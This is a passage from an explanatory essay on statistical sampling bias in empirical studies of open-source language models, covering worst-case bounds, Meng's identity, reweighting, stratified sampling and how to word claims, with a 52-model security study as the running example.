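The same calculation works for models that are on the list but lack the necessary data. Liu and colleagues' figure of 75.8% for models with vulnerable package versions leaves out the 19 models without a dependency file. Among all 52 models, the share is at least 48.1% (25 models) and at most 84.6% (44 models). In a population of 104 models, the share could be from 24.0% to 92.3%.

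The bounds work for shares because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%. The average number of security fixes per project has no upper limit, so a single unseen project with enough fixes could raise it by any amount. Medians are easier to bound. If a list covers 90% of models, the true median lies between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the listed values. At 50% coverage or less, the median could be almost anywhere.

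If the researcher studies only a random sample from the list, the bounds also have to include the margin of error. Suppose a list covers half of all models, and 40% of a random sample of 385 models from it have a permissive licence. The share on the list is probably between 35% and 45%, so the share in the population is probably between 17.5% (half of 35%) and 72.5% (half of 45%, plus 50 points). Sampling 38,500 models would narrow this range only to about 20% to 70%.

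### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

Researchers who report 17.3% as the share for all open-source models implicitly assume that the unseen models have the same share as the ones they found. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski considers it uncontroversial only for ideal randomised experiments, where chance decides which outcomes the researcher sees. Many weaker assumptions are possible. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions give narrower results that fewer people will believe.

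*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a 2020 review, recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one shrinks the bounds. For the 52-model study, with an assumed population of 104, the result would look like this:

| Assumption about the 52 unseen models | Range for the true share |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% to 58.7% |
| 20 are missing for reasons unrelated to security fixes | 12.0% to 42.8% |
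| Their share is within 10 points of the observed 17.3% | 12.3% to 22.3% |
| Their share is no higher than 17.3% | 8.7% to 17.3% |
| Their share is no higher than 17.3%, and at most 10 points lower | 12.3% to 17.3% |
| Their share is the same | 17.3% |

The row about 20 models follows *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which applies this idea to an HIV survey in Malawi. Some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. The paper treats both reasons as unrelated to HIV status, but this is more convincing for careless data collection, since people who move may differ in their risk. In a study of AI models, some missing models could be treated this way if a crash lost a random batch of search results, but not if a program timed out mostly on particular developers' models.

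If d is the largest plausible difference between the seen and unseen groups, the true share is within (1 − c) × d of the observed one. Setting d to 10 points gives a narrow range, but the researcher has to justify that limit. Díaz and colleagues found that the share of repositories with files that direct AI agents differed by about 45 points between those with more than 100 stars and the rest. If d were 45 points, the upper bound for security fixes would be about 40%, and the lower bound would stay at 8.7% because the unseen share can't fall below zero.

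We can set a one-sided bound by assuming only that the unseen projects merge more or fewer security fixes than the observed ones, without estimating how many. If they merge fewer, as their lower popularity weakly suggests, 17.3% is an upper bound for the whole population.

For vulnerable packages, the direction could be reversed. If the 71 models without data were at least as likely as the 33 measured ones to have a vulnerable version, the true share of models with one would be between 75.8% and 92.3%.

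Researchers can also combine bounds from several groups if they can defend assuming that the true share is the same in each. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients have survival rates within 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If patients of all three have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Someone studying AI models could do this with models from different years, provided the trait was equally common in each year. If the ranges don't all overlap, that assumption must be wrong.

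### Tipping points

A researcher who can't justify any limit on the unseen models can instead ask how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose Liu and colleagues wanted to claim that fewer than a quarter of open-source models have merged a vulnerability fix. The share of unseen models needed to bring the overall share to a threshold T is:

tipping point = (T − c × p) / (1 − c)

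In a population of 104, a 25% share is 26 models with fixes. Liu and colleagues found 9, so 17 of the 52 unseen models, or about 33%, would have to have fixes to reach that share. The claim therefore holds unless the unseen models are nearly twice as likely to have fixes as those in the dataset. That seems unlikely if the unseen models are mostly obscure, so the claim is much safer than it looks from the bounds of 8.7% to 58.7%.

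The tipping point depends on the population size, though less than the bounds do. With 360 models it is 26%, and it approaches 25% as the population grows. With 54 models there is no tipping point, because even if both unseen models had fixes, the overall share would be only 20.4%.

The claim that most models have a vulnerable package version is also fairly robust. In a population of 104, it would be false only if 27 or fewer of the 71 models without data (38%) had one, compared with 75.8% of those with data. A claim that at least 70% of models have one would be much less robust, because it would be false if the share among the 71 were below about 67%.

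### Whether the bounds are too wide to be useful

Worst-case bounds are an old idea in survey research. In 1954, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a related calculation for surveys with missing answers, but according to Manski, Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly notes that worst-case bounds on the effect of a medical treatment or other intervention often include zero, so they don't show whether it helps or harms.

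Manski replies that wide bounds accurately reflect what the data can show, and that researchers should accept them rather than adopt an assumption they can't defend just to get a single number. Weak assumptions also produce a result that people can accept even if they disagree about the missing data.

Cochran's objection is strong for studies of open-source models when coverage is low. A range of 2.5% to 88.1% rules out almost nothing, and its upper end requires all 308 mostly obscure models to have merged a security fix. Publishing only that range would tell readers less than the researcher knows. This justifies adding assumptions openly, as in the table above, but not reporting 17.3% alone.

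*Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which uses the method to study poverty in Australia, points out that wide bounds don't necessarily prevent researchers from comparing groups. Suppose a dataset covers 90% of company models and 80% of university models, and 70% of the covered company models and 30% of the covered university models have some trait. The true share is then between 63% and 73% for companies and between 24% and 44% for universities, so the trait is more common among company models whatever the unseen models are like. If the dataset covered only 50% of each group and the observed shares were the same, the ranges would overlap and the bounds couldn't show which group has the higher share.

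### Meng's identity and very large datasets

A crawl of a million models may seem to make all this unnecessary. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, measured how much such a dataset is worth by writing the error of an average as a product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population included in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait across the population. For a yes-or-no trait with true share P, σ is √(P × (1 − P)). ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being included and having the trait. It is positive if models with the trait are more likely to get into the dataset, negative if they are less likely, and zero if inclusion is unrelated to the trait.

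The identity follows from algebra and holds however the researcher found the models. Each model gets a 1 if it is in the dataset and a 0 if not. The error of the average equals the covariance between this indicator and the trait, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, and the indicator's standard deviation is √(f × (1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the identity.

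The product of ρ, the square-root term and σ gives the same error as multiplying the missing share by the gap between included and missing models. In the earlier example, half the models were missing, and the trait occurred in 17% of the included models and 5% of the missing ones. There, ρ is about 0.19, the square-root term is 1 and σ is about 0.31, so the error is again 6 percentage points.

The advantage of Meng's version is that it allows a direct comparison with a random sample. A random sample of n items has a typical error of σ / √n. Setting this equal to the error in the identity cancels σ and gives the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate:

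equivalent random sample ≈ (f / (1 − f)) / ρ²

Suppose a researcher crawls 1 million of 3 million models and wants to know how many have a trait that half of them have. The trait occurs in 53.5% of the models in the crawl and 48.2% of the others. Then ρ, the correlation between having the trait and being in the crawl, is 0.05, and the crawl is about as accurate as a random sample of (0.333 / 0.667) / 0.0025, or 200 models. Both have a typical error of about 3.5 points. The usual margin of error for a million models would be 0.1 points, so the researcher would be very confident in a wrong figure, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

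Population size affects the error of a biased dataset, although it hardly affects that of an ordinary random sample. Meng shows that the ratio of a biased dataset's error to the typical error of a random sample of the same size is ρ × √(N − 1), where N is the population size. With a ρ of 0.05, the biased dataset's error is about 87 times the random sample's typical error for a population of 3 million models, but only about half of it for a population of 104.

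A ρ of 0.05 can be relatively large, because the maximum possible ρ is often small. If a dataset includes 1% of a population and half the population has the trait, ρ can't exceed about 0.1, even if everyone in the dataset has the trait. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reported Trump support in surveys before the 2016 US election. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

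COVID-19 vaccination surveys could be checked against official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021, its weekly results were about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. By May, it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, while a more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points.

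*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that the framework ignores survey errors other than sampling bias and points out that a dataset's value depends on the question. It estimates that, for deciding which areas should receive resources, the Facebook survey was worth thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. A dataset of models could similarly give a wrong overall share and still be good for comparing groups. But Bradley and colleagues found that comparisons could be wrong too. The survey's ranking of US states by vaccination rate had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking in March 2021, rising to 0.78 in May. The survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was increasing.

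A researcher can't calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because it contains only included models. The calculation needs a trait whose true share in the population is known, as it was for vaccination from the official counts. Hugging Face's full list could provide one for studies of its models. Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 of the 50,000 text models on the site, and comparing its licence labels with the full list gives a ρ of 0.05. The researcher has also found training code for 40% of the 5,000 but can't check the other 45,000. The 40% would be about 7 percentage points too high if ρ for training code were also 0.05, or about 7 points too low if it were −0.05.

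This is a sensitivity analysis, not a correction, because each trait has its own ρ. For example, popularity might have a much stronger effect on whether developers publish training code than on which licence they choose. Meng suggests using values of ρ from similar datasets as a guide to what is plausible.

No study of software repositories or AI models appears to have used Manski's bounds or Meng's measure. The closest related work is *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a theoretical paper on passively collected data about social systems. It finds that adding data is a very inefficient way to overcome poor data quality, and likens this to Meng's result.

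Some published studies, however, contain the figures needed to calculate ρ. In Díaz and colleagues' study of files for directing AI agents, the 2,807 most popular repositories gave an estimate of 65.3%, while the figure for the full population was 21.7%. The error is 43.6 points, f is 0.024 and σ is 0.41, so ρ is about 0.17. By Meng's formula, the estimate from these repositories is about as accurate as one from 0.9 random draws. A single repository chosen at random would give an estimate of 0% or 100%, but its typical error would be slightly smaller, at 41 points.

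### Reweighting to known totals

Pollsters who reach too many university graduates give each graduate's answer less weight, so that the weighted sample has the same share of graduates as the population. A researcher can do the same with models by dividing them into groups of known size:

reweighted share = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × share with the trait among the group's models in the dataset)

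In the earlier example of 160 models, 40 were famous and 120 obscure, and a GitHub search found 36 of the famous and 24 of the obscure ones. Suppose half of the famous models and an eighth of the obscure ones have some trait, which makes 35 out of 160, or 21.9%. If the search finds models with and without the trait equally easily within each group, 21 of its 60 models have it, or 35%. Reweighting the two groups by their shares of the population gives 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 12.5%, which matches the true 21.9%.

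Reweighting works here because popularity fully explains which models the search found. It doesn't correct for differences in how easily the search finds models within the same group. Suppose obscure models with the trait are easier to find, perhaps because they have better documentation, so that 6 of the 24 obscure models in the dataset have it instead of 3. Reweighting then lowers the unweighted share from 40% to 31.3%, which is still more than 9 points too high.

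Reweighting also makes the result less precise. The 24 obscure models get three-quarters of the weight, so each one counts 4.5 times as much as a famous one. A standard formula, which Bradley and colleagues also use, scales the weights to average 1, then divides the sample size by 1 plus their variance. By that formula, the 60 weighted models carry about as much information as 40 unweighted ones.

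The vaccination surveys show that weighting on several plausible variables can fail to remove bias. A US Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave weighted its results by education, race, age and sex, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May 2021. Bradley and colleagues reweighted the careful 1,000-person panel using only the Facebook survey's age and gender variables. The panel overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 points in the same period. How the surveys recruited people evidently mattered more than how they weighted the answers.

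Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, tested reweighting in a simulation where they knew the true values. They treated 1,475,631 census survey records from California as the population and repeatedly drew biased samples of about 74,000 people and random samples of about 7,300. From these they estimated the share of people with a type of public health insurance in each of 281 areas. A person's chance of entering the biased sample depended partly on income, but the weights could use only age, race and sex.

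| Bias before weighting | Biased sample's worth in random draws | Typical error per area after weighting | Share of 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points | 255 | 4.0 points | 85% |
| 6.1 points | 64 | 5.9 points | 61% |
| 19.0 points | 7 | 17.5 points | 3% |

The small sample alone, with about 26 people per area, had a typical error of 13.5 points. Adding the weighted biased sample greatly reduced this error when the bias was mild or moderate, but increased it when the bias was severe. The last column is more worrying because the failure could not be detected from the intervals. Kawano and colleagues note that researchers usually don't know which of these situations they are in.

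Including the trait itself in the weighting model reduced the typical error to 5.3 points even with severe bias, which was possible only because the small sample also recorded who had the insurance. A more cautious method let the biased sample influence the result only as far as it agreed with the small one. Its error was 3.3 points with mild bias and 5.7 with severe bias, the same as a statistical model that used only the small sample and census totals. A researcher with a large crawl of models could use either method after checking the trait by hand in a few hundred models drawn at random from Hugging Face.

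Díaz and colleagues' figure of 21.7% is a reweighted result. Their reweighting is more reliable than reweighting a keyword search because the weights only had to correct for the researchers' own decision to study all of the most popular repositories.

A researcher who searches GitHub may not know the total number of models in each group. For example, existing indexes give the number of repositories with at least ten stars, but not how many of the rest contain AI models. A dataset may also include no models from some groups, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

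The researcher can still reweight the part of the population that the dataset represents and calculate worst-case bounds for the rest. Suppose 30% of models have fewer than ten stars and the dataset contains none of them. If the reweighted share for the other 70% is 20%, the share for all models is between 14% and 44%.

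## Choosing the sample and wording the claim

Researchers calculate bounds and weights after they collect the data. They can avoid some of the same error earlier, when they choose which models to collect, and later, when they word their claims.

### How studies choose and defend their samples

Of the 204 selection steps that Baltes and Ralph reviewed, only 17 were random. In 11 of those 17, researchers drew from a set they had first chosen some other way. For example, one team took 30 projects at random from a "top 500", which supports conclusions about those 500 projects but not about software in general. The other six random steps were only 3% of the 204.

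The median sample had 22 items. In 49 steps (24%), Baltes and Ralph couldn't tell where the items had come from, and they could work out the length of the original list in only 60. *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (Lefeuvre, Combemale and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Vidoni's review of papers based on software repositories. About 37% of those papers did not explain how the researchers had selected the repositories.

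Baltes and Ralph found that 86 of the 120 articles gave some justification for their samples, most often that the items were "real" (29 articles), followed by "large" (16), "representative" (13) and "diverse" (8). "Real" is a weak justification in a study of open models, because the thousands of models on Hugging Face that nobody downloads are also real.

### Seven arguments for a sample

Baltes and Ralph list seven reasonable arguments researchers can make about representativeness. None guarantees a representative sample, and each supports a different kind of claim.

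| Argument | Claim it can support in a study of open models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection: every item on the list had the same chance | A percentage for the models on the list, with a margin of error | The list may be biased or the sample small |
| Size: the sample is too large to miss a whole group | A kind of model that never appears is probably rare | Some groups may still be far too common in the sample |
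| Breadth: the sample varies widely on important traits | Two traits tend to occur together | Percentages are unreliable |
| Parameter matching: the sample has the same mix as the population on known traits | Percentages for traits closely related to the matched ones | Other traits may differ, and researchers need population totals |
| Universality: the phenomenon affects every item equally | A general statement from any sample | The phenomenon may not be universal |
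| Postmodern critique: generalising from samples by statistics is a mistake | An account of the setting studied | No percentage for any wider group |
| Practical critique: this study doesn't aim to generalise | A description of the cases studied | No percentage for any wider group |

Baltes and Ralph imagine a survey of 10,000 software developers in 100 countries, 1% of whom gave up a way of working because it hurt morale. The 1% is unreliable because the researchers didn't draw the developers at random. But a survey that broad would be unlikely to miss a large group of such people, so the behaviour is probably rare.

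Parameter matching is promising for open models because Hugging Face's full list provides population totals for file size, downloads and, where developers state them, licences. A hand-picked sample can match such totals better than a random one. In another of Baltes and Ralph's examples, 70% of 10,000 projects are open source. One researcher draws ten at random and gets only four open-source projects. A random draw of ten would include four or fewer about 5% of the time. Another researcher deliberately picks 14 open-source and 6 closed projects, matching the 70% exactly. This doesn't prove that the second sample matches the population on anything else, such as how quickly developers fix bugs.

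The last two arguments avoid the objection by narrowing the claim, so a researcher who uses either one can't then publish a percentage for "LLMs" in general. Baltes and Ralph warn against admitting bias in the limitations section and then writing a conclusion as if the results were nearly universal.

### A protocol in five parts

Maj and colleagues, whose experiments showed how much star filters can change results, ask researchers to document five things:

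1. **Population hypothesis.** The group to which the results should apply, such as "open language models with public training code".
2. **Frame oracle.** A procedure, preferably a program, that decides whether a project belongs to that group. It should use intrinsic attributes, which are properties of the project's contents, and not stars. For AI models, it could look for code that trains a model and a link to downloadable weights.
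3. **Sampling strategy.** The rule for choosing among the projects that the oracle accepts, such as 400 at random, along with the random seed (the starting number that lets others repeat the draw).
4. **Validity.** The reasons to expect that the oracle and the sampling rule give a representative sample, and anything that might prevent it.
5. **Reproduction artifacts.** Code and data that reproduce the results exactly, and that let other researchers run the same analysis on different projects.

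Maj and colleagues give an example that combines the second and third parts in a few lines of code. The code selects projects that are at least 80% JavaScript and have at least 5,000 lines of code, 12 months of history, two developers and 100 commits, then draws 30 of them at random. Readers can see the thresholds and change any they disagree with.

Maj and colleagues tried to describe four published studies in this format and had to reconstruct or guess some of the parts for each one. Three of the four papers did not discuss the validity of the selection.

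The oracle is harder to write for AI models than for JavaScript, because GitHub labels projects by programming language but not by whether they contain a model. Suppose 500 of 10,000 repositories contain a language model. An oracle that accepts 80% of those, and wrongly accepts 5% of the others, returns 400 models and 475 other projects, so more than half of its output is wrong. The researcher therefore has to check the drawn projects by hand. Checking some rejected projects too would show what kinds of model the oracle misses.

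Maj and colleagues also recommend recording each project's latest commit, because projects change after the study. A list of addresses isn't enough, since 17% of those they took from GHTorrent, an older index of GitHub, led to projects that no longer existed.

### Stratified sampling

A random draw from Hugging Face consists mostly of models that hardly anyone uses. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the models into groups, called strata, and drawing separately from each.

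Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository*, propose a scheme with three criteria. They divide models by domain (text, vision, audio, multimodal and reinforcement learning), by file size and by popularity, which they measure by adding normalised likes and downloads. Size and popularity each have four groups, called quartiles, that are meant to hold a quarter of the models each. The researcher then follows four steps:

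1. Combine the criteria, which gives 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 strata, such as large, popular text models.
2. Choose the total sample size and divide it among the strata in proportion to their size.
3. Draw at random within each stratum.
4. Put the draws together.

With 400 models, the average stratum gets five, which is far too few to draw conclusions about any one stratum. The popularity quartiles are also a problem because most models have no downloads and few or no likes. Most of those in the bottom two quartiles would therefore have the same score, and the boundary between them would be arbitrary. Fixed boundaries, such as 0, 1–99, 100–9,999 and at least 10,000 downloads, would work better. Many models also have no task label and will drop out of the sample unless the scheme includes an extra group for them.

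To estimate a share for the whole population, the researcher reweights the strata to their known sizes. If W is a stratum's share of the population, p the share with the trait in its sample and n the number of models drawn from it:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(sum of W² × p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose 10% of models are popular, and a trait occurs in 60% of the popular models and 20% of the others. The true share is 24%. A researcher can draw 400 models in several ways:

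| Method | Popular models drawn | Margin for all models | Margin for popular models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 40 | 4.2 points | 15 points |
| Strata in proportion to size | 40 | 4.0 points | 15 points |
| 200 from each stratum | 200 | 5.0 points | 7 points |

Proportional strata, which Castaño and colleagues recommend, barely improve on a simple random sample here. Equal strata give a much better estimate for popular models and a slightly worse one overall. Equal strata also require the weights, because the unweighted average of the 400 models would be 40% instead of 24%.

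Baltes and Ralph used equal strata for their own review, drawing five articles per year from each of four outlets over six years, out of a list of 1,830. Their 73% figure is unweighted, so an outlet that published few articles influenced it as much as one that published many.

### The coverage score

Nagappan, Zimmermann and Bird, in *Diversity in Software Engineering Research*, propose a measure of how much of a population resembles the sample. They call it sample coverage, but it differs from the coverage of a list because a sample of 20 projects can have a high score even if the population has 20,000.

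The researcher chooses the population and the traits that could affect the result, such as size and programming language. Two projects are similar on a numerical trait if the base-10 logarithms of their values differ by at most 0.5, which means that one value is no more than about 3.2 times the other. On a categorical trait, such as programming language, they must be identical. They count as similar overall only if they are similar on every trait. By the standard rule, a model with 7 billion parameters would be similar in size to models with between about 2.2 and 22 billion. Then:

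coverage score = projects similar to at least one project in the sample / all projects in the population

In Nagappan and colleagues' example, the population has 50 projects. Project A is similar to seven others, so a sample of A alone covers 8 out of 50, or 16%. Adding project B, which is very different from A, covers ten more projects and raises coverage to 36%. Adding project C instead, which is similar to A, raises coverage to only 18%.

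They also wrote a program that repeatedly adds whichever project raises the score most. They applied their method to 20,028 active open-source projects. Of the nine projects that added the most coverage, seven were Ruby or Python projects with fewer than 2,000 lines of code. A researcher who collected only famous projects would probably have missed that whole part of the population.

A high score supports the breadth argument but doesn't justify reporting percentages. Nagappan and colleagues distinguish diversity, where groups have about equal numbers in the sample, from representativeness, where the numbers are proportional to the population. For a population with 400 items of type X and 100 of type Y, a sample with one of each is perfectly diverse, but a representative sample needs four X for every Y. If every Y and no X has a certain trait, the diverse sample puts the trait's share at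 50% instead of 20%. *Shape of Code*, a blog on software research, objects that the method is close to quota sampling (filling set numbers for each group without random selection), and that linking it with "representativeness" is misleading. The objection is fair if researchers use the score to justify percentages, but it matters less if they use it only to find out which kinds of project are missing.

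The score also depends on which traits the researcher chooses, since each added trait makes it harder for two projects to be similar. Computing it requires data on every project in the population. That is feasible for models on Hugging Face, but there is no complete list of AI projects on GitHub.

### Describing the selection as code

Lefeuvre and colleagues designed a small programming language for describing how researchers choose repositories. Each step in a description filters a set of repositories, groups it, draws from it (at random, at regular intervals or by hand) or merges several sets. A program can run the description and report the number of repositories left after each step.

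Their example starts with 27.1 million repositories drawn at random from Software Heritage and keeps those with a commit since the start of 2023. It divides these into 475,832 repositories with fewer than five contributors and 174,563 with five or more, draws 10,000 at random from each group and merges the two samples. The program also checks the sample sizes, and calculates that 384 repositories from the first group and 383 from the second would be enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

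The larger teams make up 27% of the repositories in the filtered set, but half of the final sample. A plain average of the 20,000 sampled repositories would therefore give them nearly twice their proper weight. A researcher can correct this using the recorded group sizes, but papers often leave such numbers out.

To test the language, Lefeuvre and colleagues drew 65 papers at random from 192 long papers presented at the main conference on mining software repositories between 2021 and 2025. Researchers had selected repositories in 35 of these, and the team tried to express each selection in the language. They could do so fully for 24 papers, but the descriptions in the other 11 were ambiguous. Six of the 11 left out a criterion, for instance by requiring "a sufficient number of commits" without giving the number. Five used a property, such as popularity, without defining it. The language always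 had the necessary steps, but its designers did the translating themselves and have not yet tested whether other researchers find it useful.

Of the 35 papers, 31 included some discussion of generalisability. Most of it concerned other programming languages, other hosting sites or closed software, and researchers rarely backed it with figures about their own selection. In one paper, researchers trusted an existing dataset because its creators had already selected its contents strictly. Fourteen of the studies took repositories from earlier datasets, so one team's selection bias can easily pass to another.

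Liu and colleagues also built on another team's literature review. They removed models without a GitHub repository and split the rest into versions. This format would show those as separate steps, but they report only the combined result.

### Repeating the study on a second list

Baltes and Ralph suggest repeating a study on a list from another source, or at least checking a small sample from that source. A researcher who found a pattern on GitHub could look for it on SourceForge, an older hosting site. For open models, the second list could be repositories that developers link from Hugging Face.

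Agreement between the lists is good evidence only if they have different biases. A list of highly starred projects and a list of models from news articles could agree because both favour famous models. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that the result depends on the list, but it doesn't show which list is closer to the truth.

Small lists may not show either. Suppose 4 of 52 models on a second list have merged a security fix, compared with 9 of 52 in Liu and colleagues' dataset. The difference is about 10 percentage points, but its margin of error would be about 13 points even if both lists were random samples. With 200 models on each list and the same percentages, the margin would be about 6 points, so the researcher could conclude that the lists really differ.

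For large samples, Baltes and Ralph also suggest removing a random tenth of the items as a quicker check to see whether the result changes. This helps find results that depend on a few unusual items, but it can't detect bias from missing models, because the remaining items come from the same list.

### Statements of generality and dataset documentation

A "constraints on generality" statement is a short paragraph in which researchers specify the population to which they expect their results to apply. The psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed it in 2017 for all empirical papers in their field. Researchers explain which features of the sample and methods they think the result depends on, and which they have no reason to think matter. This makes the claim testable, unlike the ordinary remark that "results may not generalise", which no finding could contradict.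 If researchers write that a result should hold for all open models with public code, another team can show that the claim is wrong by finding that it fails for small Chinese models.

A datasheet documents the dataset itself. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format for machine-learning data. Its questions cover why the creators built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for and who maintains it. For a list of models, the most important answers are how the creators defined a model, which searches they ran and when, and the reasons for each exclusion. A search log like the one for web searches can supply most of these answers. Someone reusing the list can then judge whether it suits a different question.

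The sampling date matters because samples become outdated. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite research by Carruthers and colleagues that tracked 1,991 repositories. For every property studied, the probability that its distribution was still the same fell below 25% after five years. Open AI models probably change faster than ordinary software.

Researchers can't rely on readers to remember the qualifications. A 2014 study of GitHub projects reported that some programming languages were associated with more bugs than others. In *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), part of a long dispute over that study, Berger, Maj and colleagues examined how other papers cited it. Only 4 treated the result as an association, while 26 implied that the language caused the difference. Berger and colleagues partly blamed the study's wording, which described associations in some places but elsewhere called one kind of language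 "better" than another. The original researchers replied that they had been clear and weren't responsible for how the world interpreted their work. Whoever is right, readers are more likely to repeat a qualification if it is in the same sentence as the number.

### Rewording the 52-model claim

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that "75.8% of LLMs include vulnerable dependencies in their configuration files", but the percentage covers only the 33 entries that have a configuration file.

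"Include" is also too strong. Some projects ask for an exact version of a package, while others accept a range of versions. Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it had a known security hole. Someone who installs the project may still get a safe version, since installation tools usually choose the newest one allowed. Here is a version that fits the data:

> Of 52 open-source language models with a public GitHub repository (counting versions separately), 33 had a file listing the packages they need. In 25 of these (75.8%), the file allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. The models come from a review of programming research up to January 2024 and a later Google search for well-known models, and collection was complete by August 2025. The list excludes models without public code on GitHub and probably misses most little-known models, where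 the percentage may be higher or lower.

This wording gives the population, the list, the date and the exclusions, and states that the direction of the bias is unknown. August 2025 is when the paper appeared, and Liu and colleagues could replace it with the actual month of collection. The abstract could use a shorter version, such as "Of 33 mostly well-known open-source language models on GitHub with a package file, 25 allowed a vulnerable package version."

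The claim about security fixes needs a different last sentence:

Nine of the 52 entries (17.3%) had merged at least one pull request that the researchers identified as fixing a vulnerability. Little-known projects probably merge fewer such fixes, so the same method would probably give a lower share for all open-source language models with public code on GitHub.

The claim includes "the same method" because the result depends on how Liu and colleagues found fixes. They searched for words such as "security", "attack" and "CVE" (the prefix of the standard identifiers for security holes), which gave 914 merged pull requests. They read these and kept 100. The search would miss a maintainer who updated a vulnerable package without using any of those words. It therefore probably makes 17.3% too low as a measure of all fixes, while the missing little-known projects probably make it too high.

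Liu and colleagues also write that half of the vulnerabilities "in the LLM ecosystem" stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in Python software. Their sample here is 890 vulnerabilities, not models, and 632 of them come from three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible. TensorFlow is a tool for building AI models, but Django is for building websites and Ansible for managing servers. A more accurate claim would be about "890 known vulnerabilities in packages that the 52 entries use, 71% of them in three packages". Adding more models that use the same three packages would hardly change the 56.2 months, but adding a model that uses other packages could.

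### When a non-random sample is enough

Baltes and Ralph think it is unfair to reject a study for its non-random sample if no usable list of the population exists and nearly all comparable studies have the same weakness. They defend such samples in several situations, but only for certain claims in each.

Qualitative researchers, who study a few cases closely to understand how or why something happens, choose the cases that will teach them most. A researcher could interview the maintainers of three open models to learn why they postpone security updates, whereas a random sample might leave out the most informative projects. The researcher could describe the reasons but not say how common they are. This defence of non-random sampling applies to a minority of software research, since Baltes and Ralph classified 126 studies as mainly quantitative and 16 as mainly qualitative.

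A claim that something exists needs only one example. Liu and colleagues found that StarCoder, a model that writes code, required exact versions of two packages, tqdm and transformers, that had known vulnerabilities. This proves that a well-known open model can require vulnerable packages, no matter how many models their searches missed. Similarly, a test on hand-picked projects can show that a new tool works on some projects, though not how often it will work on others. An incomplete sample can't prove that something never happens, because a single unseen model could be a counterexample.

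Sampling also matters little if a mechanism works the same way everywhere. Baltes and Ralph's example is Fitts's law, which uses a target's size and distance to predict how long people take to point at it. The equivalent for AI models could be that any program that runs a package's faulty code is exposed to the fault, whoever wrote it. But the share of models that run the faulty code can differ greatly between famous and obscure ones, so a researcher can use this argument to defend a claim about the mechanism but not the 75.8%. The researcher also needs a reason to believe the mechanism is universal, which a sample of famous projects can't provide.

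The broadest defence is that no study can control every bias. The researchers behind the 2014 study of programming languages gave this reply to Berger and colleagues, who had pointed out, for example, that one skilled developer working on several projects in the same language could influence the results. Berger and colleagues agreed, but said researchers should make some effort to control the biases they can. They also criticised the use of stars to choose the projects, an avoidable source of bias that had brought in 17 variants of bitcoin.

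Baltes and Ralph suggest that reviewers test a criticism of a sample by naming a specific step that the researchers could reasonably have taken. A study of open models can reasonably leave out private projects, because no search could have found them. Omitting Hugging Face is harder to excuse, even for a study that needs source code. Liu and colleagues could have drawn a few hundred text models at random from its full list and looked for their code by hand, as Ajibode and colleagues did for 971 popular ones. Most would probably have had no usable code, but the researchers could have reported that share and compared the models with code to their own 52.
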